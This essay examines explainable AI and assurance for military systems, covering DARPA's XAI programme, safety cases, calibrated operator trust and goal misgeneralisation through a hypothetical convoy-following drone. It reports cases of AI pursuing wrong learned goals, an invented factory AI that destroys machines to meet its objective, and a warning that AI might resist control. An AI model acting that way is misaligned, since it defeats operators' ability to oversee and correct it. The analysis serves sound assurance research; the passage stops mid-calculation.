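# Explainability, Operator Trust and the Assurance of Military AI

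## Opaque models, objectives and what assurance means

Explainable AI (XAI) covers AI systems and add-on methods that give users reasons for an output or action. Armed forces have a particular interest in it because operators, the soldiers, analysts and others who use a fielded system, must decide whether to act on its output, and commanders must answer for the result. From 2017 to 2021 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, ran a programme called Explainable AI. Much of the hope behind the programme was that good explanations would give operators calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand.

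Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system behaves as intended and will continue to do so. Defence institutions pursue it in several ways, including testing, formal safety arguments and explanations for operators. How much explanations can contribute depends on how modern AI systems are developed and on what can go wrong in them without anybody noticing.

### How training makes a model

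Engineers wrote the rules of older autopilots by hand, such as lifting the nose if it drops or rolling slightly right if the plane banks left. After an odd manoeuvre, an investigator can go through the rules and find the one that caused it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses this as an example of a readable system, along with a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. The model has two main parameters, one that multiplies age and one that multiplies years of schooling. If the two factors are on comparable scales, anyone can compare the parameters to see which counts for more.

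A deep neural network also turns inputs into outputs using parameters, but it has millions or billions of them, each interacting with many others. Nobody sets their values by hand. Developers choose the shape of the network, gather data and define a score, which can be a loss that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones or a reward that grades actions. An algorithm then runs the network on examples, works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that improves it. After many repetitions, the developers keep whatever values result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

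The resulting model is opaque, but Rudner and Toner dislike calling it a "black box" because researchers understand its mathematical operations and can look up every parameter. What researchers can't do is translate those numbers into concepts people care about, such as why the model mistook a cat for a dog. A programmer can't tell what a parameter is for by reading it, as they could with a line of code. Examining the network piece by piece doesn't solve the problem, because a single neuron, the basic computing unit, often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to people.

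Testing a model from outside also leaves a gap because, as Barez and colleagues point out, two models with identical behaviour may produce it in radically different ways. One may rely on features that hold up in new conditions and the other on a brittle shortcut. Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its behaviour, whoever the findings are for. Many writers, including Rudner and Toner, use the word interchangeably with "explainability". The distinction is useful because a finding that helps an engineer analyse a model's workings may be useless to an operator with ten seconds to spare, and vice versa.

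### The objective developers write and the objective a model learns

Suppose a developer trains a surveillance drone in simulation, using a single network that turns camera images into flight commands. The developer wants the drone to find mobile missile launchers and keep them in view, so it gives the drone one point for every second a launcher is in the centre of the frame. That reward is the specified objective. In every training scenario, the launcher happens to drive in the middle of a convoy of trucks. By the end of training, the drone scores almost perfectly.

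A drone trained to follow launchers may have learned to do that, or it may equally have learned to follow the convoys they travel in, which are larger and easier to see from altitude. Both habits earn the same points in training. The difference appears on a real mission if a launcher turns off into a wood and the drone keeps following the trucks, steadily and skilfully. Its learned objective, the goal that best describes what the trained system actually pursues, was then to keep a convoy in view.

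The reward itself can also be faulty. This one gives no credit for staying out of sight, so a drone that flies low enough for the launcher's crew to shoot at it could still earn the maximum reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification, meaning that the training objective does not capture what the designers intended. It distinguishes this from goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns a goal that looks correct in training but is wrong in deployment. Misgeneralisation can happen even with a perfect specification, and one system can have both problems.

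Specifying a better reward therefore cannot close the gap alone. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) attributes this to how training selects models. Developers control the training objective, but training selects models by their outputs, so any goal that produces good outputs on the training data will pass. The paper's argument concerns models that perform their own optimisation, but the same selection effect occurs in much simpler systems.

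Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in a video game. They trained agents on CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, and they always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they later placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But the experimenters knew which feature to vary, and the drone's developer, who never thought about convoys, would not know this.

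Working out which goal a system has learned is an inference from behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues write it as one. Let R stand for a candidate objective and τ for an observed course of behaviour. Then

p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × p(R)

The probability of an objective, given the behaviour, is proportional to how likely a system with that objective would be to behave that way, multiplied by how plausible the objective was beforehand. If "follow the launcher" and "follow the convoy" earn the same reward on every possible training flight, the behaviour on any such flight is equally likely under either objective, so no number of training flights can change the odds between them. Only a flight on which the launcher and the convoy separate can provide evidence for one over the other. Even the CoinRun result left some doubt, because the agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of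 the level rather than simply moving right. The experimenters needed further tests, which favoured "move right".

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot around a simulated landscape. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When it was paired instead with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that bot, steering well around obstacles and accumulating negative reward, even though its observations included the reward. An operator would spot the stuck agent's incompetence at once, but an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal looks from one moment to the next as if it is working properly.

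Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with a model's behaviour if that behaviour can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. The model need not represent the goal internally, so the definition can be applied to a drone without assuming that the drone wants anything. However, more than one goal may fit the same record of behaviour.

### What an operator can receive by way of explanation

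Suppose a drone banks left and its operator asks why. Feature attribution scores each input, such as heat signature, speed or time of day, by its contribution to the output. A saliency map shows this visually by colouring the parts of the camera image that most affected the command. An explanation by example retrieves the training cases that most influenced the response. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines a counterfactual as the smallest change to the input that would have flipped the result. For example, the drone would have flown straight on without the third truck. A verbal rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, and *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) notes that developers now use large language models to generate such rationales.

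These devices can be informative. Rudner and Toner reproduce saliency maps showing that an image classifier identifies a dog from the dog itself but a sailboat partly from the ocean, which a developer would want to know. They add that such maps do not help an observer understand what might have led to a different outcome. Barez and colleagues similarly note that attribution methods indicate which inputs matter for a prediction, but not how the model represents and uses them.

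### Assurance as an argument and assurance as oversight

Safety engineers had a working notion of assurance long before neural networks became a practical concern. Its central document is the safety case, which the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), guidance for equipment projects at the UK Ministry of Defence, follows the ministry's own standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for flying a drone over an empty desert range therefore does not cover flying it over a town.

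*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the drone, one objective might be a limit on the risk of collision with other aircraft. The scope would cover a particular model, airspace and range of weather. The evidence would include flight hours, simulation results and component tests, and the argument would explain why that evidence is enough. People tend to skip the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for basing the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, without an argument connecting the two. They also object to safety cases that begin only when a finished model is ready for release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash.

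The ministry's guidance likewise starts the case at the concept stage. It calls for evidence that the system meets its safety requirements and that those requirements are valid. Engineers call these two tasks verification and validation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" Learned objectives make verification especially difficult. The convoy-following drone, for example, meets its specification in every scenario the developer thought to include, but it may not in others.

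American defence usage is close to the British. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and two partner organisations, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. The confidence applies within a defined scope and throughout the system's life. The paper lists six difficulties peculiar to AI: lack of explainability, poor data, unpredictable behaviour, change after deployment, hostile manipulation and integration with other military systems. On its account, explanations can control some risks by helping users to avoid mishaps, so they contribute to the assurance case but address a fairly small part of the list.

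*Safety cases for frontier AI* concedes that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think they do. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality. Still, a written argument gives sceptics specific claims to challenge.

AI researchers also use the word "assurance" in another sense, which goes back to a 2018 essay by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of the AI company DeepMind. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced the essay, which divides technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification concerns whether a system's behaviour matches what its designers intend. Robustness concerns whether it stays within safe limits in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Assurance covers monitoring the system and enforcing limits on it. A year earlier, *AI Safety Gridworlds*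 (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which Ortega co-wrote, had used only two categories, robustness and specification. Ortega and Maini called their scheme only "a useful categorisation" and expected their views to change, but policy briefs from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later adopted it.

For the drone, assurance in DeepMind's sense would mean a log of everything it has followed, an alarm when it tracks a vehicle that is not a launcher, a boundary it cannot cross and a recall command that works. A safety engineer would include all of these in the safety case, alongside the evidence on specification and robustness. Safety engineers therefore use "assurance" for the whole safety argument, while DeepMind uses it for one of three parts of the problem. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues is closer to the engineering sense, since it defines assurance as the broader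 process of determining whether a system performs as intended and places monitoring and intervention under "control". The engineering sense is more useful for military systems, because operators can rely on an alarm or a boundary only to the extent that there are grounds for believing it will work.

### Three questions about one system

Someone responsible for the drone might ask "will it work here?", "why this output?" and "what is it trying to achieve?" These questions call for different evidence, but people easily confuse them because all three sound like requests to understand the system.

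Trial flights over the local terrain give strong evidence about whether the drone will work there. If launchers in that region also travel in convoys, the drone will pass, but the trials will not show whether its objective is to follow launchers or convoys. Knowing the objective would not establish how well the drone performs, because a drone that does follow launchers may still lose them in snow.

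A saliency map helps explain why the drone produced a particular output. Suppose the map correctly shows that the output was influenced by the launcher in the middle of a convoy. A drone that follows launchers would produce that map, but so might a drone that follows convoys and steers by the biggest vehicle in the line. The operator knows what influenced one command but still cannot tell which objective the drone has, because an objective depends on what the system would do across many situations, including some that have not yet arisen.

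An answer to one question sometimes helps with another. If the map highlights a line of trucks at the edge of the frame but not a launcher alone in a field, an alert operator learns something about what the drone follows. But by then the launcher and convoy have separated, and the operator has to know that it matters which one the drone follows.

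## How defence institutions turned assurance into explanation for operators

DARPA's Explainable AI programme focused on explaining to users why a system produced a particular output. It began with a call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which the agency posted on 10 August 2016. DARPA argued partly from the history of AI. Early systems applied logical rules to symbols that people could more or less read, so researchers could turn a trace of the systems' steps into an explanation. But those systems were expensive to build and coped badly with the real world. Machine learning worked better but was harder to explain. DARPA expected this to limit the value of the new systems, because users would struggle to understand, appropriately trust and manage them.

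### The user DARPA had in mind

DARPA defined the programme's target as an end user who depends on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions and therefore needs to know the reasons for them. Its two examples were an intelligence analyst whose software recommends certain activity for further investigation, and a "test operator" of a newly developed autonomous system who has to decide how to use it on future missions.

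David Gunning managed the programme, and David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory led its evaluation. Their description of the work, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), kept the analyst but replaced the test operator with an operator who tasks an autonomous vehicle to drive a route. This small change is significant because a test operator has to find out whether a system is fit for use, while an operator sending a vehicle down a road generally assumes that somebody has already checked.

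The day after DARPA posted the call, Gunning's (2016) slide presentation for prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed six questions that such a user might ask a machine: why it did what it did, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, "When can I trust you?" and how to correct an error.

Most of these questions are about reliability. "Why did you do that?" comes closest to asking about an objective, and a soldier would probably answer it with a purpose, such as keeping the launcher in view. Gunning and Aha use a picture of a cat to illustrate the answer they hoped to get from a machine. The system labels the picture and adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws. These features are evidence for the label, which is about all anyone needs from an image classifier. A system that steers a drone also has an objective, which a list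 of evidence like this would leave out.

DARPA asked for research in two areas, data analytics and autonomy. In data analytics, software searches video, images and other data and recommends items to an intelligence analyst. The analyst has to discard false alarms, notice when the model no longer matches current conditions and judge whether each item supports or contradicts a hypothesis. In autonomy, a system learns from rewards how to carry out missions in a simulator. It explains its behaviour in a review after each mission, and the operator then decides which future tasks to delegate to it. DARPA wanted these explanations to cover high-level decisions, since explanations of low-level motor control would mean little to the user.

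The autonomy problem resembles that of the convoy-following drone. DARPA noted that field conditions often differ from the design specifications and that people would find ways to use the systems on missions nobody had anticipated. An operator who reviews past flights to decide whether to use the drone on a new kind of mission needs to know what it will do when the launcher leaves the convoy. DARPA had therefore identified a situation in which a wrong objective would matter, although it described the remedy as explaining decisions.

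### Three ways to get an explanation

The call assumed a tension between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha illustrate it with a graph that shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable technique, and decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable. They label the graph "notional", meaning that it shows an expected relationship rather than measurements. In response, DARPA funded a range of techniques, grouped into three strategies, so that future developers could choose their own balance.

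In deep explanation, developers keep the neural network but can choose the training data, layers or loss so that it learns features people can name. They can also train a second network to write explanations, much as existing networks caption photographs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress update (Gunning, 2017), shows a picture of a bird with a sentence identifying it as a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. DARPA noted that a second network might produce such sentences without anyone explicitly identifying the features the first network had used.

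The second strategy, interpretable models, replaces the network with something easier to read, such as a list of rules or a model of causes and effects. DARPA considered these techniques worth funding even if they performed less than optimally.

In model induction, the researcher treats the trained model as a black box, feeds it many inputs, records the outputs and fits a simpler model that behaves in approximately the same way. This method can be applied to almost any system. The call went further and suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of the system's reasoning. This was risky for a programme concerned with appropriate trust, because people can find an explanation convincing even if it doesn't report what the model computed.

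DARPA expected to fund 8 to 12 development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, according to Gunning's slides for bidders. It chose 11, which started work in May 2017. Three worked on both problem areas, autonomy and data analytics, while three worked only on autonomy and five only on data analytics. Each had to build a complete system with an explainable model and an interface that presented the model's explanations to a user.

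Their methods varied. A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could justify calling an object a bicycle. Charles River Analytics, a research company, experimented on trained networks by systematically including or removing a concept and observing the effect on the output. It used the results to build a causal model, which its software turned into a narrative. A Rutgers University team selected the few examples that would best teach a person how a model draws its conclusions.

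A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. It reviewed the relevant philosophy and psychology, drew up criteria for a good explanation and collected cases of people explaining complex systems to one another. IHMC also modelled how an explanation affects its user. In its account, the explanation first changes the user's mental model, or picture of how the system works, and may initially produce either trust or mistrust. As the mental model improves, the user performs better, and that first reaction gives way to appropriate trust and then to appropriate use.

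Gunning and Aha report IHMC's view that users must not only read explanations but also explore how a system decides and performs, especially in boundary cases, including the ways others can fool a neural network. A user who did this thoroughly would be doing something like a tester's work.

### How the evaluators judged an explanation

The Naval Research Laboratory was the programme's independent government evaluator. In the first phase, which lasted 18 months, each team picked its own test problem. DARPA planned a second phase of 30 months in which the teams would face common problems of increasing difficulty.

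The call set out how a team would be evaluated on a common problem. The evaluator gives the team training data or a simulator, and a description of the tasks users will perform. The team trains an explainable model and connects it to its interface. Users then perform the tasks while the system delivers and explains its decisions. The evaluator measures how well the model performs and how far the explanations help users understand and manage it. Finally, the evaluator runs existing machine learning techniques with a basic interface as a baseline.

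DARPA envisaged automated checks that developers could run constantly, cheaper studies with online workers perhaps once a month and intensive studies with human users once a year. Turek, the DARPA manager who later led the programme, counts 12,700 participants in its experiments in the presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*, about 10,800 of whom worked without supervision.

Gunning and Aha list four experimental conditions:

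- Without explanation: users perform a task with the explainable system, but its explanations are switched off.
- With explanation: the same system explains every recommendation, decision and action.
- Partial explanation: the system gives only some of its explanation, or a version with certain features removed.
- Control: users work with a state-of-the-art system that offers no explanations.

Comparing users with and without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations, because the underlying model stays the same. The partial condition helps identify which features of an explanation produce the effect. Comparing the silent version of the explainable system with the control shows whether making a model explainable reduced its performance. This design is sound for testing whether explanations help people. However, the list has no condition in which users receive a convincing but false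 explanation, so a team could follow it without learning whether users would be able to tell a false explanation from a true one.

The evaluators then had several things to measure. The table below lists Gunning and Aha's categories and applies each to the drone from the previous section, assuming the launcher stays with the convoy on every test flight.

| Category | What the evaluators measure | How a convoy-following drone could do well |
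|---|---|---|
| Model performance | Accuracy or performance on the task, compared with non-explainable systems | It keeps the launcher in the frame throughout |
| Explanation goodness | Features of the explanation, compared with preset criteria | Its saliency maps are clear and complete |
| Satisfaction | Users' ratings of how complete, useful and accurate the explanation is | Operators like the maps |
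| Mental model | Users' understanding of the system and their ability to predict it in new situations | Operators correctly predict that it will stay with the trucks |
| Task performance | Users' success at the task the system supports | Operators locate launchers faster |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Users' ability to know when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to | Operators learn to doubt it in snow |

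None of these measures tests whether the system's objective is the intended one. Model performance is measured on the task as the team defined it, so it misses the same errors as the reward. To score appropriate trust, the evaluator must know which recommendations were right, and that knowledge also comes from the test problem. If the launcher and the convoy separate on a test flight, the drone's performance will fall, and the team will learn about the problem from the flight itself.

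The mental-model category is the most promising, because a person who can predict a system in new situations probably understands something about its objective. But the evaluator marks each prediction against what the system does. An operator who correctly expects the drone to stay with the trucks gets full marks, even though nobody intended it to. In practice such an operator might well raise the alarm, which would be a benefit of the explanation.

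DARPA's early framework included a category called correctability, which covered identifying and correcting errors, but marked it "extra credit". According to the call, most machine learning techniques at the time could not correct mistakes. A team could therefore do well in the programme without showing that its explanations would let anyone discover a wrong objective.

This limits what the evaluation could find, but it is no criticism of how well DARPA pursued its own aim. Gunning and Aha insist that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps users, and that only experiments with people can measure it. They were right about explanations meant to support an operator, although the results were mixed on whether the explanations produced appropriate trust.

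### From opaque models to inattentive operators

As DARPA's teams were finishing their work, CSET published *AI Accidents*, a brief explaining AI safety to policymakers (Arnold and Toner, 2021). Arnold and Toner use DeepMind's three categories and thank Ortega, Maini and the company's safety team for them. In their version, an assurance failure means that people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it operates.

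Arnold and Toner write that people need to be sure a system in a high-stakes setting is acting safely and will continue to do so, which is close to how safety engineers define assurance. Engineers used to establish this for automated systems through exhaustive testing or mathematical analysis. A modern AI system performs millions or billions of calculations behind each action, so there are too many possibilities to test. Companies often check a sample of decisions by hand, but Arnold and Toner point out that a sample can show acceptable behaviour on average without giving any confidence about extreme cases.

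Arnold and Toner then discuss explanation as an alternative or addition to testing. If people could determine why a system acts as it does, they could predict what it would do in particular situations and fix problems before they caused harm. Arnold and Toner think practical methods are a long way off and in some cases may never be found. Even if researchers could work out how a system operates, its designers would still have to communicate this clearly to the people monitoring it. Bad interfaces on much simpler machines have been blamed for collisions between US Navy ships and for plane crashes.

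Operators who work with a system that is usually right come to trust it implicitly, even in situations it was never designed for. They stop monitoring it carefully, or they notice that something looks wrong and do nothing. This tendency to follow an automated output without checking it, or despite evidence against it, is called automation bias.

Arnold and Toner illustrate this with an invented accident. During a bad flu season, New York's hospitals adopt a program called Routr, which uses live data from ambulance crews, health agencies and hospitals to redirect emergency calls from hospitals that may soon fill up to others with room. It works very well through November and December. At midnight on New Year's Eve, it starts sending calls from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens. By morning those hospitals are overwhelmed, and patients are dying in ambulances stuck in traffic outside.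 Investigators later find that the dispatchers had seen the strange pattern as it developed. One dispatcher explains that Routr "had made weird decisions before that always turned out to be genius".

The scenario shows that leaving a machine alone can be reasonable. Routr's earlier odd decisions had worked, so the dispatchers had stopped treating odd decisions as a warning. An explanation might have helped. If their screens had shown that Routr was treating the Queens hospitals as empty, one phone call would have settled whether they were. But a fluent, incorrect explanation could have reassured the dispatchers further. A simpler remedy is a rule that stops the redirection when the queue at any hospital passes a limit, which would work even if nobody understood Routr.

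Arnold and Toner never reveal why Routr chose the Queens hospitals. The timing suggests a date-handling fault, but bad data could also explain it, or an objective that those hospitals somehow satisfied. Each cause would need a different repair. The investigation in the story concentrates on the dispatchers. The discussion of assurance has moved in the same direction, through steps that are each sensible, from evidence that a system is safe to the behaviour of the people watching it.

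The brief discusses wrong objectives separately, under specification. In another of its invented accidents, managers tell Optimizr, software that runs a chip factory, to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. Optimizr makes six lithography machines, worth over $100 million each, overheat and melt, which stops chip production and leaves no packaging work to interrupt. Arnold and Toner hope that testing will catch most failures of this kind, but warn that it cannot anticipate every way a system might misinterpret its instructions.

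The practice of treating intentions as a matter of specification came from DeepMind's scheme. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposes that AI systems learn what their users intend instead of following a formal description, does the same and cites Ortega's scheme for the term. This makes sense when the instruction caused the problem, as at the chip factory. The convoy-following drone is a harder case, because its developer's reward might have been adequate with more varied training flights. Arnold and Toner might call it a robustness failure, since the drone goes wrong in conditions that differ from training. Whichever category applies, somebody has to find out that the drone follows convoys before it goes on a mission. Gathering that evidence is assurance in the engineering sense, and the brief's assurance section does not discuss it.

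### Interpretability as the means to assurance

CSET had already tied assurance to explanation in a series of introductory papers earlier in 2021. The series overview defines robustness and specification roughly as DeepMind did, but it defines assurance as the effort to establish that a system "can be analyzed and understood easily by human operators". This definition only implies monitoring and omits enforcing limits, both of which were part of DeepMind's. A system with a reliable recall command and a network that operators could not understand would meet part of DeepMind's definition but not CSET's.

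The third paper in the series, by Rudner and Toner, presents interpretability "as a means to enable assurance". CSET's summary of the fourth paper goes further and describes the third as the one about assurance. According to Rudner and Toner, interpretability lets operators ensure that a system works as intended and get an explanation when it does something unexpected. An operator can ask about unexpected behaviour after it happens, but confirming that a system works as intended also requires evidence about situations in which nothing unexpected has happened yet.

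Rudner and Toner have good reason to put people at the centre, because many laws and institutions are based on the assumption that someone can explain a decision afterwards. Their example is a soldier who has to account for an action before a court-martial. If the soldier acted on a recommendation that nobody can explain, the court has little to examine. Such institutions would need explanations even if the system never made a mistake.

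Rudner and Toner also write that visualisations of what different parts of an image classifier detect do not help an operator judge whether it is accurate, fair or reliable. To understand a system fully, people would need to know how the data and the learning algorithm affected training, and whether training under different conditions could have produced a different model. That last question applies to the drone, whose training could have produced a model that follows launchers or one that follows convoys. Researchers with access to the training process could investigate this, but few operators could. Since satisfactory methods did not exist in 2021, Rudner and Toner suggested using simpler, inherently interpretable models wherever possible.

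### The Pentagon's principles and the commission's "justified confidence"

The Pentagon's documents from these years separate explanation from assurance more clearly. On 24 February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable), drawing on recommendations from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body. The board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* describes a 12-month process that included two public listening sessions.

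The traceable principle most resembles a demand for explanation. As worded in the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look*, it requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development processes and its operational methods. It also calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. Relevant personnel could include engineers, testers and commanders as well as operators, and much of what they must understand concerns how a system was developed. A system whose training data nobody had documented would fall short of the principle even if it gave operators excellent explanations of individual outputs.

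The "reliable" principle in *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a copy published by the British research network AQMeN, requires AI capabilities to have explicit, well-defined uses. Their safety, security and effectiveness must undergo "testing and assurance" within those uses throughout their life cycles. Under the "governable" principle, the department will build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and will be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

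The principles therefore separate understanding, assurance and control, whereas CSET's definition makes assurance a matter of understanding. They still do not fully protect against hidden objectives, because someone has to recognise a system's behaviour as unintended before anyone can respond by switching it off. The drone appears to be doing its job as long as the launcher stays in the convoy.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US government, addressed the subject in its final report in March 2021. The summary of the report's seventh chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, argues that if AI were unreliable or dangerously unpredictable, leaders would not adopt it, operators would not use it, Congress would not fund it and the public would not support it. MeriTalk's *Feds Offer Recommendations on Scaling AI* reports that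 the commission added a detailed framework covering five issue areas.

Like DARPA, the commission treated a lack of confidence as an obstacle to using AI. Anything that raises confidence will also speed adoption, including an attractive explanation that is wrong. The commission guarded against this by specifying that confidence must be "justified". A National Academies study of AI testing for the Department of the Air Force quotes its statement that justified confidence requires assurances that systems "will perform as intended when interacting with humans and other systems". Those assurances concern what a system does, so an operator's satisfaction with its explanations would not provide them.

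### Two lines of work that met

DARPA was planning its programme in 2015, published the call in 2016 and had teams at work by May 2017. The essay in which the safety researchers Ortega and Maini defined assurance came out in 2018, so DARPA could not have been recasting their scheme as explanation. The programme grew out of research on machine learning, human-computer interaction and the psychology of explanation, and DARPA stated its aim in terms of understanding, trust and management.

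CSET's 2021 briefs brought the two lines of work together. They took the category of assurance from DeepMind and devoted much of it to interpretability, interfaces and operators who trust systems too much. There are also signs of convergence inside the Pentagon. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees trials of military equipment under realistic conditions, published *XAI* (2022), a page on DARPA's programme. The page shows interest from the people responsible for testing, but a project listing is weak evidence that they changed how they test.

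Defence institutions recast assurance as explanation for operators only to a limited extent. The shift is clearest in CSET's definition, but CSET is a university research centre that advises policymakers, not a defence institution. In the Pentagon, work on explanation developed alongside testing and did not replace it. DARPA did establish a well-funded model of research in which explanations are designed for operators and judged by how operators respond to them.

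However, DARPA also considered people other than operators. Turek's presentation shows who uses explanations at different points in a system's life. AI experts use them to design and debug a prototype. Subject specialists use them in testing and evaluation, and the timeline includes verification and acceptance trials. Service members and commanders use them to make and justify decisions, and regulators use them to check that decisions comply with policy. DARPA also tried explanation tools on classifiers that an attacker had secretly corrupted during training, which is a job for an investigator.

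Oregon State University's team built its system for acceptance testing, the trials a customer runs before taking delivery. A programmer outlines an agent but leaves some choices open, and the agent learns how to make them through reinforcement learning. Test pilots can then search thousands of the agent's decisions and see visual and written explanations of them. The team hoped that examining the reasons behind decisions would expose flaws more efficiently and improve users' trust. These aims can conflict, because a tester who finds a serious flaw should trust the system less.

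The Palo Alto Research Center's (PARC's) work on a simulated drone is the strongest evidence against a purely operator-centred reading. According to Gunning and Aha, PARC held that explanations should convey what information a system uses, whether it understands how things work, and what its goals are. Its software used what the drone had learned to build a more readable set of policies that matched the learned ones, and it let users assess the drone's abilities and predict how missions would go. Within DARPA's programme, this was an attempt to explain what the drone was trying to achieve. Its success would depend on how well the readable policies matched the learned ones on missions outside the tests, such as one in which a launcher left its convoy. Under the programme's common measures, PARC did not have to show that the goals it presented were the drone's actual goals.

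Besides operator inattention, Arnold and Toner's CSET paper warns that an AI system "might even actively resist being controlled", either by design or through a strategy it learned in training. Their example is an airliner whose autopilot reacts to faulty wiring with a hard bank. The pilots pull back on the controls, but a stabilisation feature softens their sudden inputs and the plane crashes. Engineers could find that feature in the design documents because it was added deliberately, but a strategy learned in training would not be recorded there. Arnold and Toner give no example of a learned strategy, and their recommendations, which include accident reporting, safety research, a national test platform and international cooperation, contain no specific proposal for finding one.

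## What calibrated trust is

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, had studied trust in autopilots and factory controllers for decades before DARPA asked for explanations that would produce appropriate trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that research and proposed definitions that are still widely used.

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour, such as switching on an autopilot or firing at a target that software has picked out. Trust is only one influence on that behaviour. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it. Operators also tend to rely on automation more when they doubt their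 own skill, and to take manual control when they are confident in it. A soldier who accepts a system's recommendation may therefore trust the system, or may be too busy to check it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, an idea that *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces to Muir (1987). Trust that exceeds the system's abilities is overtrust, which can lead to misuse. Trust that falls short of them is distrust, which can lead to disuse. Both terms come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse means relying on automation too much, so that people monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Automation bias is one form of misuse. Disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted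 off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Trust can be right on average but too coarse. Lee and See say that trust has low resolution if an operator's confidence hardly changes when a system goes from excellent to poor. They also consider how specific trust is, meaning whether it follows changes in the system from moment to moment and whether it distinguishes one function from another. Their first recommendation to designers is to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

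### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its developers built it. For the convoy-following drone, performance would cover its flight record, process would cover how its network turns images into commands, and purpose would be finding launchers and keeping them in view.

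Between people, purpose concerns motives, including loyalty, goodwill and any reason to lie. Lee and See consider these the most fundamental elements of trust between people. In their view, automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, so they define its purpose as the degree to which it is "being used within the realm of the designers' intent".

This was a reasonable definition for the automation they were reviewing, because engineers who write a machine's rules by hand largely determine its objective. Training weakens that connection, so the designer's intent, which the theory relies on, becomes a less reliable guide to the machine's objective. An operator who reads in the manual that the drone follows launchers learns what the designers intended, but the drone may have learned a different objective.

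The problem matters in practice because people do form trust this way. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of purpose-based trust, before they had much experience of its performance. Lee and See also expect trust to suffer when a system's behaviour conflicts with its supposed purpose. That loss of trust would be a useful warning, but the drone's behaviour won't reveal a conflict while the launcher stays with the trucks.

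Redefining purpose as the objective the system has actually learned could repair the theory, but operators would then need evidence about that objective. *Trust in automation* advises designers to show users the automation's purpose, the basis of its design and its range of applications. Designers know all of these from their own plans, so this information wouldn't be evidence of what the system has learned.

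### What the operator has to know

A small calculation shows the value of calibrated trust. Suppose a recognition system decides whether vehicles in aerial images are missile launchers. It correctly classifies 95% of the clear images, which make up 90% of the total, but only 60% of the rest, which show vehicles under snow. An operator working alone correctly classifies 75% of each kind.

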